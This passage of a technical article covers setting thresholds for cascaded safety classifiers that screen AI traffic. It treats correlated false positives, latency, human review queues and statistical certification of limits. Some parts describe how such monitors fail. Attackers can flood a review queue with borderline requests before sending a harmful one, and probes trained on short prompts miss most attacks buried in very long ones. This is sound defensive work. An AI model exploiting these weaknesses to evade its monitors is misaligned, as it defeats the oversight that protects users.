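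**Correlated false positives** may be the most common reason why stage-wise tuning works. Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to wrongly flag the same harmless messages, such as a toxicologist's question about a nerve agent. The first stage then escalates most of the harmless messages that the second would flag, so the cascade's false positive rate stays close to the second stage's. The following table repeats the original example with correlated scores for harmless messages. Scores for harmful messages remain independent, so the stage-wise recall is 44.1% in every row.

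| Correlation between harmless scores | Second stage's false positives that the first escalates | Cascade's false positive rate | Recall with last threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.036% | 56.0% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 0.075% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.094% | 44.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.1% | 44.1% |

A correlation of 0.5 already removes almost all of the gain, because only extreme second-stage scores cause false positives. At that correlation, a harmless message with a second score of 3.3 has an average first score of 1.65, far above the first threshold of 0.36. At correlations of 0.5 and above, catching noticeably more requires escalating more, and even escalating everything gives a recall of only 46.4%.

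Anthropic reported nearly equal refusal rates for a single classifier (0.038%) and a two-stage cascade (0.036%). If scores were normally distributed, these rates would fit a correlation of about 0.7 between them. This is only weak evidence, because the classifiers differed. The agreement that Cunningham and colleagues measured between scores on jailbreak attempts doesn't confirm it either, because classifiers can agree about attacks without making the same mistakes on harmless messages.

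Correlation between the stages' false positives makes stage-wise tuning harmless by making the cascade less accurate. The jointly tuned cascade catches 58.3% of harmful messages when false positives are independent. An operator with strongly correlated stages might therefore gain more from replacing one stage with a different kind of classifier than from changing the thresholds. After the replacement, the old thresholds would probably be a poor choice.

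### Tuning one threshold at a time

With a fixed limit on false positives, alternately adjusting the two thresholds stops almost immediately and can stop short of the joint optimum. For example, the stage-wise cascade after the reset has thresholds of 0.36 and 2.77, which put its false positive rate exactly at the 0.1% limit. Lowering either threshold breaks the limit, and raising either one lowers recall. Yet the jointly tuned pair, 0.96 and 2.52, is better on both recall and cost.

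Any pair of thresholds that exactly meets the limit has this problem. The operator can avoid it by replacing the limit with a penalty on false positives. In the worked example, the right penalty is about 107 percentage points of recall for each additional percentage point of false positives, which is equivalent to the 94 wrongful refusals per extra catch calculated earlier. With that penalty, adjusting the thresholds in turn reaches 0.96 and 2.52 whether the first or the second stage starts out passing everything.

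A penalty doesn't always help, as an example with six messages shows. One harmful message scores high at both stages, and another scores in the middle at both. Two harmless messages score in the middle at the first stage and high at the second, and two others do the reverse. A strict threshold passes only high scores, and a lenient one also passes middle scores. A miss adds 3 to the loss and a false flag adds 1.

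| First threshold | Second threshold | False flags | Misses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Lenient | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Strict | Lenient | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Lenient | Strict | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Strict | Strict | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Starting from two lenient thresholds, making either one strict removes two false flags but misses the middling harmful message, so the loss rises from 4 to 5. Making both strict removes four false flags and still misses only that message, because once one stage has cleared the message, the other can be strict without causing another miss. A search over all pairs finds this setting, but a search that changes one threshold at a time does not, because either first step raises the loss.

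### What distributed detection adds

Engineers of radar and other sensor networks faced the same difficulty decades ago. Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended statistical detection theory to sensors that each make their own observation. In the standard version of the problem, every sensor sends a short message, perhaps a single bit, to a centre that makes the final decision. An AND cascade decides the same way, with each stage contributing one bit.

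If the observations are independent among harmful cases and among harmless ones, each sensor's best rule is a threshold on its own likelihood ratio. That threshold depends on what the other sensors do. For a two-stage AND cascade with free compute, the conditions are

*L*₁ > *k* · *a*₂ / *r*₂

*L*₂ > *k* · *a*₁ / *r*₁

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the likelihood ratios of the two scores, *a* and *r* are a stage's own false positive rate and recall, and *k* is the price of 107 given above. The first stage's decision matters only when the second stage would flag the message, which happens to a share *a*₂ of harmless messages and *r*₂ of harmful ones. The better the second stage is at separating them, the lower *a*₂/*r*₂ becomes and the more lenient the first stage should be.

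At the joint optimum, the first condition is *L*₁ > 0.92, so the first stage should escalate even some messages that are slightly more typical of harmless traffic than of harmful traffic. This threshold would work very badly as a final verdict, because it would refuse 17% of harmless users. Tsitsiklis makes the same point about sensors in *Decentralized Detection*, where a sensor's best messages may be very poor if read as final decisions. This is a good reason not to judge a first stage by its accuracy alone.

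Both conditions must hold at the same time, and more than one pair of thresholds may satisfy them. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) notes that one can find all the solutions and keep the one with the lowest cost. At each solution, no change to a single sensor helps, but this doesn't show that the solution is the best one.

Even identical sensors may need different thresholds. Tenney and Sandell gave an example, but it added an extra penalty when both sensors were wrong, which favours different thresholds. Tsitsiklis found an example that counts only errors in the final decision. The equivalent safety cascade has two independent classifiers that each grade messages low, middle or high. Half of all messages are harmful. Each classifier grades 80% of harmful messages high, 20% middle and none low, and spreads harmless messages equally over the three grades.

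| Thresholds | Recall | False positive rate | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass only high grades | 64% | 11.1% | 23.6% |
| Both pass high and middle grades | 100% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| One of each | 80% | 22.2% | 21.1% |

The gain from using different thresholds is about one percentage point here, and it shrinks in large networks. Tsitsiklis proves that with two hypotheses and one-bit messages, as the number of sensors grows, the error rate falls as fast with one well-chosen threshold shared by every sensor as with any other arrangement. But the shared threshold must suit the whole network. In another of his examples, each sensor uses the rule that would suit it if it were deciding alone, reporting whichever hypothesis makes its observation more likely. The error rate can then fall more slowly than the best possible rate by an arbitrarily large factor.

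Without independence, the general problem becomes much harder. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) studied its discrete version in *On the complexity of decentralized decision making and detection problems*, which is NP-hard even for two sensors that send one bit each. A threshold on each sensor's likelihood ratio may no longer be the best rule, so the search has to consider every way of assigning a 0 or a 1 to each possible observation.

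An operator with two fixed classifiers has an easier problem, because each stage already has a score and only the thresholds need to be set. The operator can compare a hundred pairs of thresholds by counting what happens to each stored message under each pair, and correlated errors don't make this search harder. The hardness result is not a reason to skip the search, because it applies when the operator also wants to choose freely which kinds of input each stage escalates, as with the learned routers described earlier.

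### A check on logged scores

A team can tell which of these cases applies to its classifier by using stored scores for a random sample of ordinary traffic and a collection of known attacks. Every stage must have scored every message in both sets, including those the first stage would clear. For a two-stage AND cascade, the check has four steps.

1. Replay the cascade on the ordinary traffic and compare the share it flags with the limit. Nearly all of this traffic is harmless, so the share is close to the false positive rate. In the worked example it would be 0.036% against a limit of 0.1%.
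2. Find the ordinary messages that the second stage would flag if used alone, and count how many of them the first stage escalates. The independent version of the example gives 36%, which is the same as the first stage's escalation rate. A correlation of 0.5 gives 94%.
3. Lower the second threshold until the cascade flags as much ordinary traffic as the limit allows, then measure recall on the attacks again.
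4. Repeat step 3 for about twenty other escalation rates, from a tenth of the current rate to double it, and plot recall against cost.

The first two steps need no labels and take a few minutes. If the cascade is already near its limit and the first stage escalates nearly everything the second would flag, a better split of the false positives would help little, and the first threshold is mainly a choice between recall and compute. If the cascade flags much less than the limit even though the first stage escalates most of what the second would flag, the second-stage target is too strict for real traffic. This seems to have happened when Anthropic set that target on WildChat.

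Step 3 would recover 12 of the 14 points lost in the original example, without a search. Step 4 matters most when a lower escalation rate gives the same or higher recall, since the team is then paying for second-stage runs that do harm. In the version with two 0.1% limits, however, raising the escalation rate from 0.1% to 17% would increase recall from 14% to 58%. A team whose first stage escalates very little should therefore extend the range in step 4 well beyond double the current rate.

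With three or more stages, the team should repeat step 2 for each stage, counting how many of the last stage's flags that stage would let through. It should also start the threshold search from several different settings. If all the searches end at about the same recall and cost, that is some evidence that the search isn't stuck at a point where improvement requires changing several thresholds at once.

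## How do latency and limited review capacity change the best thresholds?

The cost formula *c*₁ + *g* · *c*₂ gives an average, which is enough to predict a computing bill. But a system with a low average delay can still keep some users waiting a long time. When people make the final decision, each case they review also delays the cases behind it.

### Mean and tail latency

Suppose the first stage takes 10 milliseconds (ms) and the second takes 500. If the first stage escalates 5% of messages, the mean delay is 10 + 0.05 × 500 = 35 ms, too short for users to notice. But one message in twenty takes 510 ms, so engineers also track the slowest messages, often using the 99th percentile, the delay that at most 1% of messages exceed. With 5% escalated, the slowest 1% have all been through the second stage, so the 99th percentile is 510 ms.

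The table applies these times to the AND cascade from the worked example, with 0.1% of harmless messages flagged in every row. In the last column, the second stage takes 250 ms plus a random extra time, exponentially distributed with a mean of 250 ms, because message length and server load vary. The mean delay is the same with or without this variation.

| Escalated | Recall | Mean delay | 99th percentile, fixed second-stage time | 99th percentile, varying second-stage time |
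|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.9% | 58.3% | 95 ms | 510 ms | 967 ms |
| 10% | 57.3% | 60 ms | 510 ms | 836 ms |
| 5% | 52.9% | 35 ms | 510 ms | 662 ms |
| 2% | 43.7% | 20 ms | 510 ms | 433 ms |
| Just under 1% | 35.6% | 15 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |

If the second stage always takes the same time, the 99th-percentile latency is 510 ms when at least 1% of traffic is escalated and 10 ms when less is. An operator who allows 510 ms should escalate 17% of traffic. One who allows only 500 ms has to escalate less than 1%, which raises the best first threshold from 0.96 to 2.33 and lowers recall by 23 percentage points. Neither operator should choose a rate between 1% and 17%, because that would reduce recall without improving the 99th-percentile latency.

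The trade-off is more gradual when processing times vary. If 2% of messages are escalated, half of those take longer than the 99th-percentile latency, and if 5% are escalated, a fifth do. Escalating more messages therefore raises the 99th percentile even if no single message takes longer.

A system that escalates 0.9% of traffic would meet a limit on 99th-percentile latency even if the second stage took a full minute. The delays also fall repeatedly on the same people, such as the chemistry teacher from the first section, whose ordinary questions often look suspicious. An operator should therefore also set a separate limit on the delay for escalated messages.

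### Deadlines

Some systems have to classify every input by a fixed time, for example before a car's camera delivers the next frame. *Faster Classification of Time-Series Input Streams* (Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues, 2025) studies cascades that must meet such deadlines. As in the digit-reading networks described earlier, each classifier except the last can pass an input on, here by answering "I don't know". In one example, four classifiers take 1, 11, 100 and 200 units of time and can settle 10%, 20%, 90% and 100% of inputs, and each can settle every input that the weaker ones can.

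One can use these numbers to find the cascade with the lowest average latency for a given deadline. The total running time of the whole cascade has to fit within the deadline, because some inputs go through every classifier.

| Deadline | Classifiers in the best cascade | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all four | 110.9 | 312 |
| 305 | first, third, fourth | 111.0 | 301 |
| 250 | first, second, fourth | 170.9 | 212 |

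The 305-unit deadline barely raises the mean time, but the 250-unit deadline raises it by more than half because it rules out running both slow classifiers.

Agrawal and colleagues also save time when successive inputs are alike. Suppose the last frame needed the third classifier, and there is a 75% chance that the next frame is equivalent. Running all four classifiers in order then takes an average of 111.7 time units. Starting at the third takes 105.0, while trying the first and then skipping to the third takes 103.5, because the first is so quick. On synthetic workloads, choosing a new sequence after each input reduced the average time by 8.8% compared with always starting at the first classifier, and by 5.3% compared with the best earlier method. A safety cascade could send the next message of an escalated conversation straight to the second stage, but this would save very little time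 if the first stage is a probe.

### Running stages in parallel

An operator can start both stages at once and cancel the second if the first clears the message. This shortens the delay for escalated messages by the first stage's running time, but the second stage also runs for that long on every message the first clears. For example, if the stages take 10 and 500 ms and 5% of messages are escalated, the delay for those messages falls from 510 ms to 500, and the second stage's workload rises from 5% to 6.9% of what it would be if it checked every message. If the first stage took 200 ms instead, the delay would fall from 700 ms to 500, but the second stage's workload would rise to 43%.

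The stages can also work on different messages at the same time. This increases throughput, the number of messages the system handles per second, but doesn't make any single message faster. The slower stage limits throughput, so with one machine per stage, the average time between finished messages is the larger of *t*₁ and *g* · *t*₂, where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the stages' running times and *g* is the escalation rate. With running times of 10 and 500 ms, the two are equal at an escalation rate of 2%. A stricter first threshold increases throughput only while the escalation rate is above 2%. Below that, it lowers recall without increasing throughput.

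Adding machines to the second stage moves this point, so the operator should choose the thresholds and the hardware together. *Cascadia* (Jiang, 2025) does this for cascades of language models that answer requests. Compared with single models and an earlier cascade system, its method met latency targets 2.3 times tighter on average and increased throughput 2.4 times, at the same answer quality.

Batching is another way to increase throughput, but it makes delays longer. Graphics processors are most efficient when they process many inputs together, so a system may wait until it has a full batch. Suppose 100 messages arrive per second and the second stage takes them in batches of 16. If the first stage escalates 20% of messages, the first message in a batch waits about 0.75 seconds for the other 15. If it escalates only 5%, that wait is 3 seconds. A stricter first threshold can therefore lengthen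 the delay for the messages it still escalates, unless the system also limits how long a batch may wait. *A Throughput-Latency Co-Optimised Cascade of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Kouris, Venieris and Bouganis, 2020) criticized earlier image cascades for relying on large batches. Its design, which used custom hardware, had similar throughput gains with much less added delay.

### A speed-up that came mostly from loading images

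Hossen, Mistry and Kamal (2026), in *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge*, built a cascade for clothing factories that runs on a small, inexpensive computer. A tiny first stage checks each fabric picture for anything unusual, and a full detector then examines the suspicious ones. The cascade took 74.3 ms per image, compared with 101.4 ms for the full detector alone.

The cascade loaded and decoded the next image while the detectors were working, whereas the full detector alone did each step in turn. Hossen and colleagues attribute 91% of the gain to this overlap and only 9% to the cascade itself. The first stage escalated 53% of images, so total detector time fell by just 5%. They estimate that with the same overlapped loading, the full detector alone would need only 53.6 ms per image, which would make it faster than the cascade, but they did not test this.

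The 91% depends on how one counts the time when both detectors run. Hossen and colleagues added the two running times, as if one detector waited for the other. They also give a formula for detectors that run fully in parallel, and by that formula about 93% of the gain would come from the detectors instead. The two share one graphics processor, so they probably can't overlap that much, but only the missing test could settle the question.

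The cascade saved so little detector time because Hossen and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch all 20 defective images in the test set. At that threshold, the first stage also flagged 49% of the sound images, so 85% of escalated images were false alarms. With a false positive rate of 1%, detector time would fall by about 45%, though loading an image would still take longer than examining it. Nobody has checked how many defects the first stage would miss at that rate.

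### Checking a reply while it streams

An operator can hold back a reply until a classifier has read all of it, or show it as the model writes it and stop if it turns harmful. If the system holds back a 500-token reply written at 50 tokens per second, the user sees nothing for 10 seconds, plus the time for the check. Streaming removes this wait, but if a second stage takes 500 ms, another 25 tokens of a harmful answer appear between the escalation and the verdict. Delaying the whole stream by half a second would keep those tokens off the screen, and users would wait only that much longer for the first word.

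Streaming also changes the effect of a threshold, because the classifier checks each reply many times. Suppose a threshold flags 0.1% of harmless replies with one check. With *n* independent checks, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for 10 checks, 10% for 100 and 39% for 500. The real increase is smaller because each check rereads most of the same text, so the checks are far from independent. But adding earlier checks to the final one cannot reduce false flags. Escalations also increase. A first stage that escalates 5% of replies with one check would escalate 40% with ten independent checks.

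Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *From Judgment to Interference*. They trained classifiers on complete replies, then applied them to each reply either once at the end or after every token. When checking after every token, they flagged a reply after *k* harmful verdicts, choosing the best *k* from 1 to 10 on validation data. They also trained a monitor for unfinished replies. The table gives the share of harmless replies that each method flagged.

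| Model | One check at the end | Check after every token | Monitor trained for unfinished replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion parameters | 3.1% | 9.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

Li and colleagues blame the increase on the classifiers' training, which included no unfinished replies. The last column supports this, since the specially trained monitor also checks every token. On average, it stopped a harmful reply after processing only 18% of it. But even its lowest false positive rate, 2.1%, is about twenty times the 0.1% limit in the worked example.

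*k* acts as another threshold. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the monitor's precision from about 84% to 98% and lowered its recall from about 99% to 91%. Precision would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where far fewer replies are harmful than the 44% in this dataset.

An operator can set the threshold for a streamed reply by recording the highest score that each harmless calibration reply reaches, then choosing the threshold that only 0.1% of these scores exceed. If the system requires *k* harmful tokens, the operator records the *k*th-highest score instead. For a probe with a moving average, such as Anthropic's, the operator records the highest value of the average.

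### People as the last stage

An operator can rent more servers within minutes, but a review team's capacity is fixed from one day to the next. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021) used queueing theory and simulation to study this problem at Facebook, which had thousands of reviewers.

Ten reviewers who take six minutes per case on average can together handle 100 cases an hour. The table assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times are exponentially distributed.

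| Cases escalated per hour | Mean wait for a reviewer | Average number of cases waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 minutes | 1.6 |
| 90 | 4 minutes | 6 |
| 95 | 10 minutes | 16 |
| 99 | 58 minutes | 95 |
| 100 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The mean wait is *P* / (*K* − *λ*). Here *P* is the chance that every reviewer is busy, *K* is the number of cases the reviewers can handle per hour, and *λ* is the number that arrive per hour. As *λ* approaches *K*, the denominator approaches zero. The last column follows from Little's law, by which the average number waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait.

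A very small change in the threshold can therefore change the wait a lot. If 100,000 messages arrive per hour and their scores follow a standard normal curve, a threshold of 3.09 escalates about 99 of them. Raising it to 3.12 reduces that to about 90 and cuts the wait from about an hour to four minutes.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, uses the same queueing model to argue that an operator can't choose the escalation rule separately from the number of reviewers. If the expected wait is longer than the time in which an action can still be undone, the review is useless, and the operator has to add reviewers, escalate less or block that type of action. *SARC* also requires the system to deny by default any action that no reviewer can check in time. In a chat service, an overloaded queue would then cause wrongful refusals. Allowing unreviewed requests by default would let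 an attacker fill the queue with borderline requests and then send a harmful one.

### Thresholds that follow the backlog

A threshold that works on ordinary days can cause long delays after a short surge. Suppose reviewers handle 800 cases a day and normally receive 780. Then 1,000 a day arrive for five days, leaving a backlog of 1,000 cases. If the threshold stays the same after the surge, the backlog shrinks by only 20 cases a day and takes 50 days to clear. Raising the threshold enough to escalate 10% fewer cases would shorten this to about 10 days. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors are very costly, makes the general point that limiting how much reviewers handle doesn't limit the backlog. The operator also has to regulate how many cases enter the queue.

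Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive the best rule for a queue of this kind. The system should escalate a case when

expected cost of the classifier's decision ≥ cost of a review + *V*(*q* + 1) − *V*(*q*)

where *V*(*q*) is the expected future cost with *q* cases in the queue. This resembles the earlier expected-gain rule, except that the price of a second opinion now includes the delay it causes to others. Suppose the team from the table has 25 cases waiting and receives 95 an hour. It will take about five hours to catch up, and around 475 cases will arrive in that time. One extra review uses 36 seconds of the team's capacity, so it adds almost five hours of waiting in total. With no one waiting and a reviewer free, it might add none.

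Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold never falls as the queue grows, provided that each additional waiting case costs at least as much as the one before. They also prove that if the cases that must be reviewed to meet the safety standard exceed the reviewers' capacity, then whatever the thresholds, either the queue grows without limit or some of those cases go unreviewed. Their simulation is less useful. They report 55% lower costs than with a fixed threshold, but they give the capacity of five reviewers as 7.5 tasks a minute, when at 1.2 tasks a minute each the reviewers could handle only 6.

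Reviewers can also spend less time on each case. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI drafts. In that model, a busier queue raises the level of risk a draft needs to get reviewed and shortens the remaining reviews.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, offer a rule that doesn't require calculating *V*. It sends a post to reviewers if

*β* · *r* · *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

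where *r* is the expected loss per period from leaving the decision to the classifier, *ℓ* is the number of periods for which people view the post, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With *K* types of post, they set *β* to 1/√(*Kℓ*), using the longest lifetime for *ℓ*.

One of their simulations has two types of post, each with a lifetime of 500 periods. The classifier has fairly high confidence that the first type is harmless (*r* is about 0.08) and very low confidence about the second (about 0.35). Under the rule, a post of the first type joins the queue only if at most one other post is waiting, while a post of the second type joins if at most five are.

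Reviewers in this simulation could handle 75% of incoming posts most of the time and 17% during regular shortages. Lykouris and Weng compared each policy's loss with that of an ideal system that has the same reviewers but no waiting. The backlog rule's extra loss stayed close to zero for all lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. For policies that ignored the backlog, the extra loss was much higher and generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. One of these policies was given the arrival rates and the number of reviewers at every moment, and it sent the reviewers exactly as much as they could handle on average, a load at which waits grow without limit.

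The theoretical results match the simulation. Sending reviewers nothing, or everything, can cause an extra loss proportional to a post's lifetime. A fixed threshold that keeps any type of post from reviewers does as badly as sending nothing in the worst case, when every post is of that type. Under the backlog rule, the extra loss grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, so a post that stays up four times as long adds about twice the loss. The theory also shows that no fixed, non-random policy can improve on the square root in general. All these results assume that reviewers are always right.

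The rule also depends on *r*, which a platform has to learn from its reviewers' decisions. In another example, 95% of videos are harmful, but the system has no reviewed videos to learn from. Text posts stay up much longer, so their queue is always longer, and reviewers always take from the longest queue first. So they almost certainly never see a video, and the system keeps treating videos as harmless. Lykouris and Weng fix this by adding a priority queue with room for one post, reserved for types on which the classifier still has too little data.

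## How far can thresholds set on past data be trusted?

The worked example assumes that the operator knows exactly how scores are distributed, but a real operator has to estimate the distribution from a calibration set. A small set may be unrepresentative by chance, and even a large one describes only past traffic. Future traffic may differ because attackers adapt or for unrelated reasons.

### How many examples a low limit needs

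Suppose a cascade flags none of *n* harmless examples. That looks perfect, but a cascade with a true false positive rate of *α* would do the same with probability (1 − *α*)ⁿ. To rule out rates above *α* with confidence 1 − *δ*, the operator needs this probability to be at most *δ*, which requires

*n* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

Anthropic's production system refuses 0.05% of traffic. Showing with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is no higher than 0.05% takes 5,990 harmless examples with no false flags, or about 9,500 with one. For a limit of 0.1%, at least 2,995 are needed, again with no false flags.

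The formula assumes independent examples, and a thousand messages from ten conversations provide much less evidence than a thousand from different users. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes that monitor AI agents, and one experiment had only 23 independent harmless tasks for calibration. Even a 10% limit on the false positive rate requires 29, so the procedure did not set a threshold. Without that rule, the reported false positive rate would have been zero.

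Recall estimates are uncertain for the same reason. If a cascade catches 90 of 100 independent attacks, its true recall on attacks of that kind could plausibly be from 82% to 95%. Many attack collections also contain near-duplicates. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AUROC* that all the prompts in one widely shared set made the same underlying request, so they built a new version with 850 different requests.

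### The order-statistic rule

An operator might choose the lowest threshold that flags at most 0.1% of the harmless calibration messages. With 10,000 messages, that allows 10 false flags, and the true false-flag rate will exceed 0.1% about 58% of the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulated this practice on 1,000 datasets with a 5% limit, and about half of the thresholds had true rates above the limit.

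Their remedy adds a safety margin of exactly the right size:

1. Set aside *n* harmless messages that played no part in training, and sort them by score.
2. Treat each score as a possible threshold, and count the messages above it. Call this number *f*.
3. Calculate the chance that a classifier with a true false positive rate of *α* would flag *f* or fewer of the *n* messages.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which this chance is at most *δ*.

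The chance in step 3 is a sum of binomial probabilities, so the rule works for any classifier and any distribution of scores. An operator can apply it to a whole AND cascade by fixing the first threshold and assigning the lowest possible second score to every message that the first stage clears. The table shows this for the worked example, with a 0.1% limit, 95% confidence and the first threshold at 0.96.

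| Harmless messages | False flags allowed | Average true false positive rate | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% | 51% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 947 | 0.095% | 58% |

With the smallest sample, the safety margin lowers recall by about 11 percentage points. With fewer than 2,995 messages, the rule gives no threshold because, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes, if a threshold at the highest score can't guarantee that the limit is met, no lower threshold can.

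Even for the large samples in the table, reviewers only have to label the messages that score above the lowest threshold under consideration, because messages below it can't be false flags. For 100,000 messages of ordinary traffic, that may be one or two hundred.

A weaker guarantee limits only the average false positive rate over all possible calibration sets. With 10,000 calibration messages and a 0.1% limit, it allows 9 false flags instead of 4, but the threshold then exceeds the limit for 46% of calibration sets. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues) offers both kinds of guarantee for alarms that monitor text as a model writes it. In its tests on mathematical reasoning and red-team data, a simple calibrated threshold was competitive with more elaborate monitors based on sequential tests.

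### Why a search favours lucky thresholds

The order-statistic rule covers one threshold. A joint search compares hundreds or thousands of settings, and each one adds to the chance that a bad setting passes by luck. Suppose a setting's true false positive rate is just above 0.1%. It has a 2.9% chance of producing 4 or fewer false flags on 10,000 harmless messages, which is few enough to pass. Among 100 such settings with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 95%. The search is then likely to choose it, since settings that flag too much usually also catch more harmful messages.

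Neighbouring thresholds flag many of the same messages, so the danger in a real search is smaller than this, but it doesn't disappear. The digit-reading cascades described earlier met their error limits on the 5,000 digits used for tuning and exceeded them on new digits.

In *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), the operator lists the settings in advance and uses the calibration set to test, for each one, the hypothesis that it breaks the limit. The operator keeps the settings for which the test rejects this hypothesis. The tests are strict enough that, with probability 1 − *δ*, every setting kept meets the limit. The operator can then choose any of them, such as the one with the highest recall on the same data.

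The simplest way to make the tests strict enough is the Bonferroni correction, which divides *δ* by the number of settings. It works for any set of tests but requires more data than necessary. For a grid of 2,048 threshold pairs, each pair must pass its test at a level of 0.05/2,048. With a 0.1% limit, passing requires at least 10,616 harmless messages without a false flag.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this loss. Before looking at the calibration data, the operator orders the settings, normally from strictest to most lenient. The operator then tests each one in turn at the full level *δ* and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if the earliest bad setting in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most *δ*. For one threshold and a limit on false positives, this gives the same threshold as the order-statistic rule.

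CascadeFilter has two thresholds, and He and colleagues arrange its 2,048 threshold pairs into 32 sequences, one for each value of the first threshold, and give each sequence a level of *δ*/32. The table shows the three approaches applied to a safety cascade, with 100,000 harmless messages and a 0.1% limit.

| Method | False flags allowed |
|---|---|
| One sequence, with the first threshold fixed in advance | 83 |
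| 32 sequences, as in CascadeFilter | 71 |
| Bonferroni correction over 2,048 pairs | 61 |

The difference was larger in CascadeFilter itself, where labels were scarcer. He et al. report that costs were 2.4 times as high with a Bonferroni correction over the whole grid, and 2.65 times as high with stage-wise tuning instead of a joint search. Nobody has audited these figures.

Learn then Test can also enforce several limits at once, such as limits on false positives and escalation. A setting has to pass a test for each limit. The tests can all use the same level, because a setting that breaks a limit is accepted only if it passes the test for that limit. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 8,000 calibration images to search about a million pairs of thresholds for an image classifier with two error limits. They used a more flexible form of fixed-sequence testing, in which a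 setting's share of *δ* moves to neighbouring settings when it passes. With *δ* at 10%, the chosen pair broke a limit in 10% of trials, the most that *δ* allows.

### What certification costs in practice

Pona and colleagues tested how much difference certification makes for their cascade, which escalates inputs by predicted benefit. They aimed for an accuracy of at least 80%, with 90% confidence. In each of 500 trials, they randomly split 1,586 examples in half, set the threshold on one half and checked it on the other. One version accepted a threshold only if it passed a fixed-sequence test, while the other used the same data but accepted any threshold with an observed error of 20% or less.

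| | With a statistical test | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that broke the accuracy target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials that produced a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of inputs escalated | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The first row counts trials that produced no threshold as successes. Among trials that did produce one, 8.5% missed the target with the test, which is within the permitted 10%, and 44% missed it without the test. The version without a test selected the threshold with the fewest second-stage calls that appeared to just meet the target, so about half of its choices fell slightly short. Using the test more than doubled the number of second-stage calls, and in a third of trials there was too little evidence to certify any threshold.

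Certifying an escalation limit is easier because it needs no labels. With a limit of 30% and the same confidence, Pona and colleagues' thresholds exceeded the limit in 3.0% to 8.6% of trials, depending on the second-stage model and on how they narrowed down the candidates.

CascadeFilter's certificate has weaker experimental support. He et al. repeated the calibration 20 times in each of 13 settings, allowing a 5% chance of failure. The system missed its target in 9 of the 260 runs, but six of those were in one setting, finding cancelled bookings. If the guarantee held there, the probability of six or more failures in 20 runs would be about 1 in 3,000. He et al. say the counts conflict with an earlier version and still need checking against the logs, so the problem may be in the records or the program rather than the mathematics.

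### A guarantee on accuracy and rare harm

Half of the examples in Pona et al. were high-stakes, so certifying 80% accuracy also put some limit on how many of those could be missed. But if only one message in 10,000 is harmful, a cascade that clears every message could easily be certified as 99.9% accurate. He et al. also warn that their certificate guarantees nothing about recall, precision or performance on the rarer answer.

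An operator who wants a guarantee on recall has to test on harmful examples. Certifying a recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence takes at least 14 examples, and with only 14 the cascade must catch them all. With 100, it must catch at least 87. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 100 harmful messages by random sampling would mean labelling about a million. Operators use red-team attacks instead because they are much easier to collect, but the certificate then applies only to attacks that resemble them.

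Reports from users can reveal that recall is lower than an operator believes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) shows that if a platform has correctly removed *T* posts and has confirmed *C* reports of harmful posts that it missed, then

recall ≤ *T* / (*T* + *C*)

With 900 correct removals and 100 confirmed misses, recall is at most 90%. The count *T* must include correct removals by all of the platform's systems, or this limit will be too low. The method works best for public posts, because in a private chat the person who receives a harmful answer has often asked for it and is unlikely to report it.

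### When new inputs differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that future messages come from the same distribution as the calibration set. When they don't, a probe can miss far more attacks. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on short prompts, and it missed 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% of attacks in very long ones. As the first stage of an AND cascade, it would have limited recall on the long-prompt attacks to 12%, however good the second stage was.

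An attention probe averages over all the tokens in a prompt, so a short harmful request can have little effect on the score when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Another type of probe uses the highest score of any token. One version flagged 82% of harmless long prompts but only 1.1% of ordinary short ones, probably because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score. Using a probe like this as the first stage would be very expensive, because it would escalate most of the long prompts, which had more than 900,000 tokens on average. If cost is proportional to length, escalating one of them costs as much as escalating 900 prompts of 1,000 tokens.

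Neither failure appeared in the validation data, which contained no long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in training, the attention probe missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training took 22 times the resources.

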